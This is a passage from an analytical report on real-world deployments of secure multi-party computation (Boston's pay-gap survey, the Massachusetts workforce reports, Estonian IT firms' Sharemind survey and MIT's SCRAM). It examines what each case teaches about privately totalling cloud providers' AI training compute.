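The server's software prevents the council from computing a total until at least five employers have submitted data, though the mathematics would also work with two. This minimum applies to the session as a whole, not to each cell of the table. If only one of five employers had any women in a given job category, the total for that cell would be that employer's own figure.

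Lapets and colleagues set no formal limit on how much the output could reveal about the inputs, and suggested differential privacy for later work. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) instead uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about a number, to calculate how much publishing the sum reduces that uncertainty.

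The answer depends on how many honest contributors there are besides the target. Baccarini and colleagues call these spectators, and their unknown figures act as noise. If all the figures come independently from the same normal distribution, a target with *n* spectators loses

½ log₂((*n* + 1)/*n*) bits.

The loss is about 0.13 bits with five spectators and 0.03 bits with 24. For figures distributed like salaries, Baccarini and colleagues put the loss at under 5 percent of the original uncertainty with five spectators and about 1 percent with 24. Boston's minimum of five employers provides slightly fewer than five spectators. There are four when the council tries to infer one employer's figure, and only three when another employer tries, because it can subtract its own figure from the total.

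The percentages can mislead because they depend on the unit of measurement. Counting the same salaries in dollars instead of tens of thousands of dollars raises the starting entropy but leaves the loss in bits unchanged, so the percentage loss is smaller. In the normal case, the loss in bits narrows the range of plausible values for the target by about 9 percent with five spectators, 18 percent with two and 29 percent with one.

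A bigger difficulty is that the model assumes contributors of similar size. That suits individual salaries, but the Boston employers submit payroll totals. If a large hospital is grouped with four small firms, the combined total can be close to the hospital's own payroll.

Repeating the computation reveals more. If one contributor drops out and everyone else's figures stay the same, the difference between the two totals is exactly that contributor's figure. Baccarini and colleagues found that two runs leak least when half of the spectators change between them. Even then, keeping the loss under 5 percent takes seven spectators instead of five. Boston's sessions are far enough apart for pay to change, which makes this subtraction much less precise.

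### Reputation, liability and contracts

The Boston team thought the server and the council had good reasons not to collude. The council had started the study and wanted it to succeed. The university's Hariri Institute, which ran the server, depended on its reputation for integrity. Bestavros and colleagues argue that cryptographers' usual models of a rational cheat overlook such reasons because they consider only a single run, and institutions that expect to keep working together have more to lose by cheating.

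The council also had a legal reason not to cheat. Institutions had refused to hold the payroll data because they might be sued over it, and the council would take on that risk if it obtained the data by cheating. By following the protocol, it might gain some legal protection for having used good practice.

I find nothing in the published accounts to suggest that either party cheated, but the argument covers deliberate collusion better than theft.

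An intruder who copied the server's files and stole the council's private key would have everything the two institutions would have if they colluded, and the institutions' reputations would offer no protection.

The two institutions have also grown closer. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) describes the council as "housed at BU", and Neha Gondal, a sociologist at the university, analyzed the 2025 data with the council's staff. Analyzing totals together breaks no rule, but an employer that relies on the server and the analyst to check each other would presumably prefer them to be housed at separate institutions.

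Some employers wanted legal protection as well as the cryptography. Lapets and colleagues report that these participants insisted on a non-disclosure agreement with both the council and the university, even though the data each institution would hold contained no meaningful information. Company lawyers are familiar with such agreements and can approve one without evaluating the random masks.

Lapets and colleagues thought a different contract would serve employers better, and proposed a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties that a court could enforce. It would forbid combining the masks with the masked figures, the one act that exposes everyone's figures. Enforcement would still be hard, because two parties can compare files in private without leaving a trace in the protocol. The penalties would matter mainly if an insider talked or the raw figures surfaced.

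The contract would also need a court with power over both parties. The team considered one existing survey program that spread the data over three servers outside the United States, but they worried that American employers would not know what remedies they had if the servers' operators colluded.

### The code in the browser

The method assumes that the employer's browser masks the figures. Each time an employer opens the survey page, the browser runs whatever code the server sends. An altered page could send the true pay figures along with the masked ones, or generate masks that the server's operator can predict. The later steps would look normal and the total would still be correct.

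Bestavros and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst and the host of the code could change the software to leak secrets, and again count on reputation to deter them. The source code is public, so outsiders can check it for flaws, but this does not prove that the server sent the same code to a given employer on a given day.

Lapets, Dak Albab and colleagues noted in *Role-Based Ecosystem for the Design, Development, and Deployment* (2019) that Amazon was the only distributor of the code, because the university rented its server from Amazon Web Services. The team recognized this problem while discussing possible attacks with the employers. They suggested dividing the delivery of the code among several organizations, so that no single one could alter it unnoticed.

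### Participation and results

About 40 employers took part in the first session in 2015. The Boston Women's Workforce Council published its first report after the second session, in 2016. The table combines the council's counts, from *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*, with the university team's.

| Report | Employers | Employees | Share of Greater Boston workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
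| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 | 11% |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,705 | 16% |
| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 | 14% |
| 2025 | 101 | 125,000 | 11% |

The 2016 report found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar a man earned, according to the City of Boston's *First-of-its-kind report on Greater Boston gender wage gap released*. In the 2017 data, for each dollar paid to a white man, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. Lapets and colleagues write that the gap was larger than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated.

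The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *BWWC 2021 Annual Report Data* (2021) shows a pay gap of 30 cents in 2021, unchanged from 2019 despite the pandemic. The gap fell to 21 cents in 2023 and 12 cents in 2025. Wojtanik reports in *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* that the 2023 data contained about 10,000 more employee records than the 2021 data, which would make roughly 166,000. By 2025 the number of records had dropped by about a quarter.

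Some of the latest improvement could therefore come from a change in who took part. The university attributes the improvement to more women in senior jobs and a fall in men's pay, but Gondal said the reason for that fall could not be determined from the data. The council cannot recalculate the 2023 gap using only the employers that returned in 2025, because it never had their individual figures. When TSMC and UMC left the chip industry's capacity statistics, a collector with the raw data could have removed their figures from earlier quarters. Under MPC, the participants would have to plan for such a comparison before they submitted anything.

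Himmelsbach and colleagues say that, in return for taking part, each employer can privately see how it ranks against the others without learning who they are. The masking protocol can only add, so it could not produce a ranking by itself. Rankings are also an additional output, and they leak information beyond the totals.

### The Pacesetters overflow

In January 2018 the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce launched Pacesetters, a program to get large and mid-sized companies to buy more from local minority-owned businesses. Nine companies took part in its first data collection, which lasted a week that March. Each company entered four figures about its spending and dealings with such businesses, and a modified version of the pay-gap software added them up across the companies.

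The software accepted no number above 2³² − 1, or 4,294,967,295. At least one company entered a larger number and got an error. Other companies had already submitted their data, so the university team had to enlarge the modulus mid-session without looking at anyone's figures.

The pay example shows why converting shares to a larger modulus is awkward. Employer A's shares are a masked figure of 235 and a mask of 815. Their difference is 420 modulo 1,000, which is the correct figure, but 9,420 modulo 10,000. Correcting the result requires knowing whether the original addition wrapped around past 1,000, and finding out directly would mean comparing two shares that nobody is allowed to see together. The team made the conversion inside a second MPC system, JIFF, which can perform any calculation on shares, and rebuilt all of them modulo 2⁴⁰. That raised the limit to about 1.1 trillion.

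Lapets and colleagues say the repair revealed nothing about the other companies. The error did reveal that one participant's figure was above 4,294,967,295. They add that anyone could have inferred this from the company's public earnings reports, so the harm was probably slight.

A similar message might reveal more about a cloud provider, because its earnings reports do not give its training compute. In a group of four or five, a message that one figure is too large may be enough to identify the biggest provider and set a lower bound on its figure. Choosing a generous modulus at the start takes almost no extra work. Error messages and calls to technical support are harder to plan for because the protocol's guarantees do not cover them.

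### How cloud providers differ from Boston's employers

Cloud providers have the same problem that led Boston's employers to use MPC. Their figures could hurt them if a rival or litigant obtained them, and removing the companies' names would hide little because outsiders know so much about each company. They also need only sums. Lapets and colleagues found that computing time hardly mattered in Boston, where collecting the data took days and the arithmetic took seconds or minutes. Adding a few compute figures would be even easier.

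The number of contributors is much less favorable for a compute total. Boston's reports combined data from 69 or more employers, while a compute total might have only four or five contributors, which might not meet Boston's minimum. Boston's employers also come from many industries, so a citywide pay total reveals little about any one competitor. A compute total could reveal more because it covers a single market.

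False figures would also matter more in a training compute total. Employers copy their entries from payroll systems into categories they already use for federal reports. Training compute has no equivalent reporting categories, and a provider would have to estimate part of it. An error by one employer among a hundred usually shifts the result slightly, but an error by the largest cloud provider could change the total by a third.

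There is also less reason to rely on reputation for compute totals than there was in Boston, where neither the council nor the university had any use for a particular company's payroll. A government agency that received the compute total might well want the figures behind it, and so might a rival that ran the server. Participation in Boston is voluntary, unlike the filings behind the later Massachusetts workforce reports, and employers joined after publicly promising to help.

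Cloud providers have a technical advantage over the participants in the Boston computation. Boston's protocol is weak partly because its users had only web browsers and nobody knew in advance who would take part. Cloud providers are few and well known, and they already run servers, so they could use a protocol that detects tampering and tolerates more collusion. When someone asked the Boston team what to do if you trust none of the computing parties, the team said to become one. That would be routine for a cloud provider but hardly feasible for a small employer.

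Cloud providers could not reuse Boston's hosting arrangement, however. In a pay survey, Amazon only delivers the code. In a compute survey, it would also contribute figures, and its rivals would be entering theirs into a page that only Amazon's servers supplied.

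## The Massachusetts workforce reports: MPC after compulsory filing

In 2024 Massachusetts passed a law requiring larger employers to file workforce data, and the state chose the Boston pay-gap team to analyze the filings. The team still uses MPC, but employers now send the state readable forms instead of masked data, so officials hold each employer's figures before any cryptography begins.

### What the law requires

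Governor Maura Healey signed the Frances Perkins Workplace Equity Act on July 31, 2024. The act's filing requirement, in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 105E* (2024), covers employers that have at least 100 employees in the state and must already file a workforce report with the federal government. Private and nonprofit employers file the EEO-1, which counts employees by sex, race and job category and resembles Boston's spreadsheet. State and local governments file a similar form, the EEO-4, every two years. Unions and school districts have their own forms.

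The Secretary of State collects the forms and passes them to the state's labor office. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 27* (2024) requires the labor office to publish combined figures for 20 industries. The forms it holds are exempt from public-records requests. An employer that fails to file gets a warning the first time, a fine of up to $500 the second time and up to $1,000 the third.

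The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *Workforce Data Reporting FAQs* tell employers to upload a PDF or image of the same form they sent to the federal government. The state's instructions don't mention the random masks used in the pay-gap survey, and private employers' forms contain no payroll figures. Some of Boston University's publicity gives a different impression. *From Data to Policy* (2025) says the law requires "anonymized payroll data", and *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains the system by describing the survey's masks.

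### From readable forms to published tables

In early 2026 the university received the forms in weekly batches. The labor office's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) explains that the research team kept them in an access-controlled room, on computers never connected to the internet. Some forms were handwritten. Software turned the page images into numbers and compared each row and column with the total printed on the form. Where a private employer's figures were off by more than 20 people, the team reviewed the form and corrected them. The team also checked all the public employers' data by hand.

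Both officials and researchers could therefore read individual employers' figures. In the Boston pay-gap survey, neither the university nor the council could do that without the other's help.

MPC protects the next stage, the analysis. *From Data to Policy* names the software as ORQ, a system built at the university to run database queries on secret shares. The Boston protocol can only add, whereas ORQ can also sort, filter and match records. In *ORQ*, Baum and Buxbaum (2025) describe versions with two, three and four computing servers. All three have a corruption threshold of one, as in Boston, and the four-server version also stops if it detects tampering. Baum and Buxbaum assume that different organizations manage the servers and do not collude.

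The state's reports do not identify the version used or who operated the servers. The 2026 report mentions only that the team set up the privacy software on "our computers". If the team ran every server, MPC would still protect the data from an intruder who broke into one of them, and it would keep analysts from browsing employers' records. But employers would be trusting a single institution, where people had already read the forms.

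The last stage is differential privacy. According to Boston University's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*, the system adds noise during the encrypted calculation, so an analyst can see the noisy counts without seeing the exact ones. Boston's council, by contrast, receives exact totals. The state could still work out exact counts from its own copies of the forms, so the noise protects employers and employees only from readers of the published tables.

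### The 2026 figures

| | Private and nonprofit employers | State and local government |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions received | 2,294 | 57 |
| Forms successfully extracted | 1,962 | 34 |
| Forms used | 1,526 | 34 |
| Employees covered | about 760,000 | about 71,000 |
| Share of the relevant workforce | 37% | 57% |
| Epsilon | 1.1875 | 1.9 |
| Margin of noise, 95% of the time | ±45 people | ±13 people |
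| Pay data | none | four salary bands |

The state's press release, *Healey-Driscoll Administration Releases 2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026), gives 1,526 and 34 as the numbers of submissions received, but these are the numbers of forms the team used.

The margin of 45 people covers only the noise. The team estimates that reading errors in the private employers' data add up to at most 15,823 people, or about 2 percent of the total. It thinks the true figure is lower, because some errors cancel out and others are in the printed totals it used for checking. The reading errors are spread over many counts, but a count for a large group could easily be off by more than 45.

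### Why a compulsory survey missed most workers

The law produced far more data than the voluntary compact, which had 101 employers in 2025. Yet the private employers' forms covered little more than a third of the workforce they were meant to describe. Coverage of private employers was only slightly higher in the first year. The labor office's *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2025) estimates that 3,014 forms covered about 40 percent of private employees and 36 forms covered about 15 percent of school district employees. The team did not track which employers filed in both years, so it warns against reading the difference between years as a trend.

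Unreadable forms account for only a small part of the gap. The team could not extract data from 332 of the private employers' submissions in 2026. If those resembled the rest in size and in the share that covered Massachusetts, including them would have raised coverage from 37 to about 43 percent.

The 37 percent coverage figure is also not a compliance rate, because it is a share of everyone in Massachusetts whose employer files the federal form, and some of those employers don't have to file with the state. The state law exempts federal contractors with 50 to 99 employees, and a national chain with only 60 employees in Massachusetts would not have to file there either. The rest of the gap presumably comes from employers that should have filed and did not. They face a warning and then a $500 fine, which gives them little reason to file promptly. The state has not said how many of these employers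 there were.

Private employers' filings also lack pay data, which the pay-gap campaigners most wanted. The federal government collected this data for 2017 and 2018 and then stopped. Massachusetts asks only for a copy of the federal form, so its reports cannot measure the private-sector pay gap. The smaller voluntary survey does measure it. Public employers do report salaries, but the top band starts at $70,000 and contains about three-quarters of their employees.

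Even the headcounts may not continue. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that collects the EEO-1, proposed abolishing it (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026). On December 8 the commission voted 2–1 to end the requirement (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*, 2026). The Massachusetts law applies only to employers that are federally required to file. Once that requirement ends, private employers may no longer have to file with the state unless the legislature amends the law.

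### Whose privacy the noise protects

In differential privacy, epsilon limits how much a published result can depend on one protected unit. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one unit is missing from *D*′. For any set *S* of possible results,

P(result in *S*, given *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(result in *S*, given *D*′),

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. With an epsilon of 1.1875, removing one unit can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 3.3.

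The guarantee means little unless readers know whether a unit is an employee or an employer. The 2026 report says the noise prevents re-identification of "any individual person or organization" but does not define the unit. It links to the team's software for extracting data from the forms, but not to the code that adds the noise.

The published numbers are enough to rule out the employer as the unit of privacy. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 employees, and the true health care count is *T* without it and *T* + 3,000 with it. The published count falls within 45 of the true count 95 percent of the time. It therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of falling within 45 of *T* + 3,000 if the hospital is in the data, and at most a 5 percent chance if it is not. These probabilities differ by a factor of at least 19, but the stated epsilon allows a factor of at most 3.3.

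The same argument applies to any employer that changes a count by more than 90 people. Every employer the law covers has at least 100 employees in the state, so nearly all of them would change their industry's count by that much. For public employers, the stated epsilon allows a factor of 6.7, and the argument applies to any change of more than 26 people.

The numbers fit noise meant to protect one employee. With Laplace noise, the standard kind, a team that used all of its epsilon on a single count would get a 95 percent margin of ln(20)/1.1875, or about 2.5 people. The actual margin is 18 times as wide, which is plausible because the team divided epsilon among many tables.

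The noise can therefore hide whether a particular nurse is in the data, but not roughly how many people the hospital employs. This matters because organizations with 2,500 or more employees account for 46 percent of the private workforce in the report. Adding their figures to those of other employers protects them instead. If only one employer in an industry had filed, the industry's count would reveal its headcount to within a few dozen people.

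Some industries are small enough for this to be a concern. Mining accounts for less than 0.5 percent of employees in the data, and the 2026 tables show its workforce as 100 percent male and 98 percent white. The report's methodology mentions no minimum number of employers per count.

For headcounts the harm is probably modest, since many large companies publish approximate figures themselves. But the problem affects business statistics generally. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) argues that noise scaled to one person is too weak, because the results can reveal a business's employment and wages too precisely. But noise large enough to hide all of Disneyland Resort, which has about 36,000 employees, would make the statistics for its region meaningless.

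Webb and colleagues propose a compromise that makes it hard to tell a business's true figure from others within a chosen band. The method does not hide whether a business is in the data, because the existence of a business like Disneyland is already public knowledge. Larger businesses get bands that are wider in absolute terms but narrower relative to their size.

Like Disneyland, cloud providers would participate publicly and keep only their figures secret. If the noise in a compute total were scaled to hide one customer or one training run, the publisher could truthfully announce a small epsilon while leaving each provider's total exposed. Hiding the total of one provider out of four would take far more noise.

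### What a compute-reporting law could do differently

A legislature could require cloud providers to report their training compute and still not get a usable total, because the total would be of little use if the largest provider didn't file. Massachusetts can still publish percentages from an incomplete set of 1,526 forms, though they may not represent the whole state. A regulator would notice at once if one of four cloud firms failed to file, but it would need penalties that matter to a company of that size. A standard electronic format would avoid most of the trouble Massachusetts had with reading forms.

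The law would also need its own definitions of who must report and what counts as training. If it borrowed them from a federal rule, it could lose its basis when an administration changed course, as happened to the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule.

Secrecy depends mostly on how providers file their figures. A law could require each provider to split its figure into shares and send them to servers under separate control, with the agency receiving only the total. The duty to report would be just as binding, and the servers could record who had submitted without learning the figures. Alternatively, the law could follow Massachusetts and have providers file readable figures first. Providers would then have to trust the agency, because using MPC afterward could not hide figures its officials had already seen.

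The Massachusetts team found and corrected mistakes because it could read the forms, and an auditor could compare a provider's readable filing with its records. A law that required providers to file secret shares instead would need another way to catch false figures.

If officials need each provider's figure anyway, for example to enforce a threshold, they can add the figures up themselves. MPC would then be useful mainly for limiting what outside analysts see. Providers would have to rely on the agency's security and on a confidentiality clause that a later legislature could repeal.

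## Estonian technology firms: competitors running the servers

In 2011, a group of Estonian technology companies used MPC to compare their finances, and three of them ran the servers. The companies had to trust rivals, as cloud providers might have to, whereas Boston's employers had relied on a university and a nonprofit council that did not compete with them. The Estonian system could also sort hidden figures, which Boston's masking protocol could not do.

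### Why the companies wanted newer figures

The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications (ITL) had more than 60 members. They could already compare themselves using an annual government report, but its data were more than half a year old when it came out. Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson describe the association's plan in *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis*. It would collect figures twice a year and save time by not auditing them. Members would report their revenue, number of employees, share of exports and added value each time, and their labor costs, training costs and profit once a year.

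Under the original plan, the association's board would collect the figures, remove the names and send members a report. The board consisted of the heads of competing companies, so members had more reason to fear it than the association's staff. Talviste (2016), in *Applying Secure Multi-party Computation in Practice*, adds that this fear might lead members to submit false figures or not take part. Cybernetica, which makes the MPC software, reports that most members wanted anonymization so that larger companies could not abuse smaller ones' data (*In Depth Industry Market Analysis and Reports using Sharemind Technologies*).

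The figures needed to stay secret for only about half a year. *Deploying secure multiparty computation for joint data analysis* (Talviste, 2011), a master's thesis about building the system, states that all seven would then appear in the government's report. Cloud providers do not publish their training compute later, so a leak could harm them more.

### Splitting a figure among three servers

Cybernetica's software, Sharemind, uses the same additive secret sharing as the earlier example with four cloud providers, but with three servers and a modulus of 2³². For each figure, a company's browser draws two random shares, calculates the third and sends one share to each server over an encrypted connection.

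Browsers at the time had no dependable source of secure random numbers. If a single server had supplied them, its operator could have worked out the shares. The browser therefore asked each of the three servers for 32 random bytes and combined them, so even two operators together could not predict the result. As in Boston, companies still had to trust the code on the web page, which came from the association's site.

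### Adding and comparing hidden figures

Suppose company A has 40 employees and company B has 30, with arithmetic modulo 1,000 to keep the numbers short.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Value, modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 512 | 301 | 227 | 40 |
| Company B | 118 | 640 | 272 | 30 |
| A + B | 630 | 941 | 499 | 70 |
| A − B | 394 | 661 | 955 | 10 |

As in the earlier example, each server can add or subtract the shares in its own column without contacting the others.

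The servers compare two companies by computing whether A − B is positive or negative. Modulo 1,000, results from 0 to 499 can count as positive and results from 500 to 999 as negative. But one server's share isn't enough to determine which half the result is in, because that depends on all three shares and on the carries when they are added. Sharemind works in binary, where the highest bit of the difference gives the sign. *Sharemind* (Bogdanov, 2013) describes a protocol that extracts this bit in eight rounds of messages for 32-bit numbers. The answer, *c*, is 1 if A is larger and 0 if not. It stays split into shares, so the protocol doesn't reveal to the servers which company is larger.

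The servers then put the two figures in order without looking at them:

larger = A × *c* + B × (1 − *c*)

smaller = A × (1 − *c*) + B × *c*

This means multiplying hidden numbers, which also takes communication. Written out in shares, A × *c* is (A₁ + A₂ + A₃)(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃), or nine small products. Server 1 can calculate A₁*c*₁ by itself, but A₁*c*₂ combines shares from two servers. Sharemind solves this in four steps:

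1. The servers replace the shares of both numbers with fresh ones. Each server sends a random number to the next, adds the one it receives to its own share and subtracts the one it sent. The shares change but their sum does not.
2. Each server passes its fresh shares to the next server, so that every server holds two of the three shares of each number.
3. Each server calculates three of the nine products and adds them up. The three results are shares of A × *c*.
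4. The servers refresh these shares too.

Sorting repeats the compare-and-swap operation. An ordinary sorting program often chooses its next comparison based on the last result, which would reveal the order to the servers. Sharemind makes the same comparisons whatever the figures are. For four figures, one such sequence is first with third, second with fourth, first with second, third with fourth, and second with third.

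The published accounts give no running time for the Estonian survey. The first version used bubble sort, which needs 136 comparisons to sort 17 figures, or more than a thousand rounds of messages for each indicator. At 10 milliseconds per round, that would probably take less than a minute. For the second collection, the team switched to a faster method that can make several comparisons at once. Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson concluded that speed was no longer the bottleneck and that setting up and running the servers needed more work.

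### Three competitors and one administrator

Cybernetica, Microlink and Zone Media hosted the servers. All three belonged to the association and submitted their own figures. Bogdanov and colleagues thought this would deter them from colluding, since each wanted to keep its data private. Cybernetica calls them "perfect" hosts because they competed with each other.

The protocol needs an honest majority, so at least two of the three servers must not collude. While the shares are in storage, two dishonest operators learn nothing, because they lack the third share. During a multiplication, however, each server holds two shares of each number, so any two servers have all three between them. Two operators who pooled what they saw while the system sorted revenues could reconstruct every company's revenue. The protocol therefore tolerates only one dishonest operator, as in Boston.

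Sharemind's designers accepted this limit for the sake of speed. They also doubted that adding servers would help much. *Sharemind*, an earlier paper on the software by Bogdanov, Laur and Willemson, argues that it is hard to find more than a handful of independent organizations that can protect a server properly and have no motive to work together.

In practice, the Estonian companies lacked even this protection. The hosts provided their servers for free and wanted little work, so one person administered all three. Talviste (2015), in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*, acknowledges that this administrator could have recombined the original figures. According to the doctoral thesis, Cybernetica also had administrative access to the other two companies' servers, and no contract prohibited collusion. Members were therefore trusting Cybernetica much as they would have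 trusted an accountant, though the system still kept their named figures from the board.

Sharemind's guarantees also assume semi-honest servers. An operator whose server sends false messages may learn something about the inputs by seeing how the published output changes. Bogdanov points out that keeping the output from the server operators reduces this risk, but the Estonian hosts received the reports because they were members of the association.

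### Turnout and feedback

The association invited 29 companies to submit figures for 2010. Only seven had completed the full-year form by the end of February 2011, and four had completed the form for the second half of the year. After two extensions, the numbers rose to 17 and 12. The association left out profit that year because it thought the economic crisis might make companies reluctant to report it.

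The servers sorted the figures on March 22, but members did not get the reports until April 28, almost four months after the year ended. That was still faster than the government, but by less than the association had hoped. Most of the delay came from late submissions and the board's requests for more analysis, which faster cryptography would not have fixed.

Twelve companies answered a feedback survey during the second collection, later in 2011. Eight had read the material about security. Seven said the security measures were the reason they submitted their data, and five would have submitted it anyway. Eight were willing to provide more data, such as average salaries or staff turnover. Only one said it used the results to make business decisions, while another eight said they learned about the state of the industry from them.

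In *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis*, the longer version of their paper, Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson (2011) take the survey as evidence that MPC gives companies enough assurance to submit sensitive data. The evidence is weak because the survey went out with the data collection, so it provides little information about companies that stayed away. All three researchers also worked for Cybernetica. In addition, respondents had read a description of three independent hosts that did not quite match the actual arrangement.

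### What the sorted lists revealed

The board wanted the original values without names, rather than totals, because it had not yet decided how to analyze them. To make companies harder to recognize, the servers sorted each indicator separately, so the lists did not show which figures belonged to the same company. For example, the top revenue figure and the top export share might belong to different companies.

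Extreme values could still identify a company. Anyone who knew which member was the largest could attribute the highest revenue to it, and probably the highest headcount and labor costs too. Companies could also find their own figures in the lists. One member recognized five of its six figures and complained that the sixth was missing, but Talviste suspected that the company had forgotten what it entered.

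The board then asked for ratios, including added value per employee, and these may have undone much of the protection. Suppose the lists show added values of €6,000,000 and €900,000, headcounts of 100 and 20, and ratios of €60,000 and €45,000 per employee. The ratios fit only if the company with €6,000,000 has 100 employees and the other has 20. With 17 companies, a spreadsheet can check all 289 possible pairings immediately. If the ratios were exact to the euro, few wrong pairings would fit by chance.

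Another report compared the two periods. Some companies had completed only one of the two forms, so the servers used only the 11 that had completed both. They could select these companies because each company's identity was stored openly beside its hidden figures. Boston's council could not make such a comparison when its participants changed. A compute statistic would need this kind of comparison whenever a provider joined or left, and storing identities with the shares would make it possible. However, it would also let the server operators run new calculations that the providers never agreed to, so each operator would have to check every request.

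### Why the association stopped

Bogdanov and colleagues described the system as in continuous use, but the association used it only for the two collections in 2011. Talviste wrote in 2015 that the board no longer felt a need for the extra privacy and had switched to a more open method. The doctoral thesis a year later cites a board member for a different reason, that Estonian technology companies were too unlike each other for an anonymous comparison. At most 18 of the association's 70 members were comparable, and some of those did not take part, which left too few for statistical conclusions.

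Both reasons could be true, and neither reflects well on the software that Talviste helped deploy. The second matters less for cloud providers, because a government that wants total training compute can add up very different providers, whereas a company comparing itself with its peers needs them to be similar.

Cybernetica's *Sharemind MPC* still presents the survey software as a product. In 2015, researchers used the software to link Estonian tax and education records and study whether students with jobs were slower to graduate. Two government technology agencies and Cybernetica each ran a server on their own premises, which corrected the main weakness of the earlier arrangement. According to a UN handbook (2023), Estonia's data protection agency examined the controls and concluded that the study processed no personal data. That opinion concerned privacy law, so it would not settle a cloud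 provider's questions about competition law.

### Cloud rivals as hosts

Suppose A, B and C from the earlier four-provider example run the three servers. Computing only the total requires no multiplication, so no server holds more than one share of any figure. Colluding hosts would gain almost nothing from the shares, because they could already subtract their own figures from the published total.

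If there is a fifth provider, E, however, three colluding hosts could see D's and E's figures separately, whereas subtracting their own figures from the total would give them only the sum of the two.

The providers might want the servers to compare figures, for example to check that nobody supplies more than 25 percent before releasing the total. The check is meant to protect the providers, but with Sharemind's protocol it would make collusion easier, because any two hosts could work together to reconstruct the other providers' figures. Slower protocols remain safe even if all but one of the servers collude.

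Hosts' need to protect their own data also deters collusion less than it seems to, because A and B could exchange only the shares that belong to C and D and keep their own figures private. Two large cloud providers would have a strong interest in a third's numbers. Competition law would discourage such a swap, since it could be an illegal exchange of information, but the swap would be as hard to detect as collusion in Boston.

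In a 2008 Danish auction, the sugar company Danisco and its beet growers traded production contracts, with 1,229 bidders taking part. Danisco ran one server, the growers' association ran another and the researchers who supplied the technology ran the third. Danisco and the growers were on opposite sides of the market, so each had good reason to keep its side's bids from the other. Rival cloud providers are all on the same side, so a closer equivalent to the Danish arrangement would be one server run by a provider, one by a group representing its customers and one by an outside institution.

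Cloud providers could easily avoid Estonia's problem with the shared administrator, because each has its own staff to run a server and review the code. However, they should not copy its sorted lists, because four unlabeled figures of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would hide very little in a market where everyone has a good idea who is biggest.

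## Cyber losses and bank exposures: totals among a few large firms

Two projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are closer to the cloud market in number of participants than the surveys in Boston and Estonia. One collected data on the cost of cyberattacks from about seven large companies. The other showed how three of America's biggest banks could total their real-estate loans. The economist Andrew Lo worked on both.

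### Losses that companies keep quiet

Companies that suffer cyberattacks rarely share the details. They worry about their public image and about competitors learning how they defend themselves, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that companies often refused to send their figures to a trusted collector because they feared a leak, as the lawyers in Boston had.

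De Castro, Lo and colleagues at MIT presented an alternative, Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement, in *SCRAM* (2020). The companies that tried it averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. The team wanted large companies because their staff could help design the questions and gather the answers internally.

Each company marked which defenses it used from a standard list of nearly 200. It also entered its monetary losses from attacks over two years and the defenses that had failed in each attack. The losses came from about 50 incidents.

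The failures that cost the group most were failures to stop malware, block unauthorized network ports and manage security logs, each of which accounted for more than $1 million. The losses from unblocked ports were a surprise because every company had said it blocked them.

*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) describes SCRAM as a fairly simple prototype that could only count and add. Staff had to enter the data by hand on terminals with no network connection, and one company got the format wrong. That mistake might explain why MIT News and Help Net Security report seven participating companies, while *Mind the Gap*, a later paper from the same group by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, reports six.

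### Adding numbers that nobody can decrypt alone

SCRAM used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add numbers while they stay encrypted. Normally, whoever holds the decryption key can read every company's entry as well as the sum. In the threshold version, each participant holds one part of the key, and decrypting anything requires all the parts.

*Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (Asharov, Jain and colleagues, 2012) sets out a scheme of this kind. Its co-author Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer, later helped to develop SCRAM. A toy version with two companies, whose losses are 40 and 30, shows the main idea. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000, and the number 7 is public.

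1. Each company picks a secret key, multiplies it by 7 and publishes the result as its public key. The two public keys add up to a common key, 259.
2. Each company draws a random number. It multiplies this by 7 to get the first half of its message. It multiplies the same random number by 259 and adds its loss to get the second half.
3. A server adds up the first halves, then the second halves.
4. Each company multiplies the sum of the first halves, 322, by its secret key and publishes the result, called a partial decryption.
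5. Anyone can now subtract the partial decryptions from the sum of the second halves, 984.

| | Secret key | Public key | Loss | Random number | First half | Second half | Partial decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 12 | 84 | 40 | 15 | 105 | 925 | 864 |
| Company 2 | 25 | 175 | 30 | 31 | 217 | 59 | 50 |
| Sum | | 259 | **70** | | 322 | 984 | 914 |

The answer is 984 − 914 = 70. The random parts cancel because the common key is 7 times the sum of the secret keys. That sum is 37, but nobody has to calculate it.

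This toy example is not secure, since anyone can divide 84 by 7 to get the first company's secret key. The real scheme replaces the single public number with a large table of numbers and adds small random errors to the results. Finding the keys then requires solving a problem called learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer. The errors stay small enough to remove from the final answer. Companies also add larger errors to their partial decryptions, because these might otherwise reveal more than the total.

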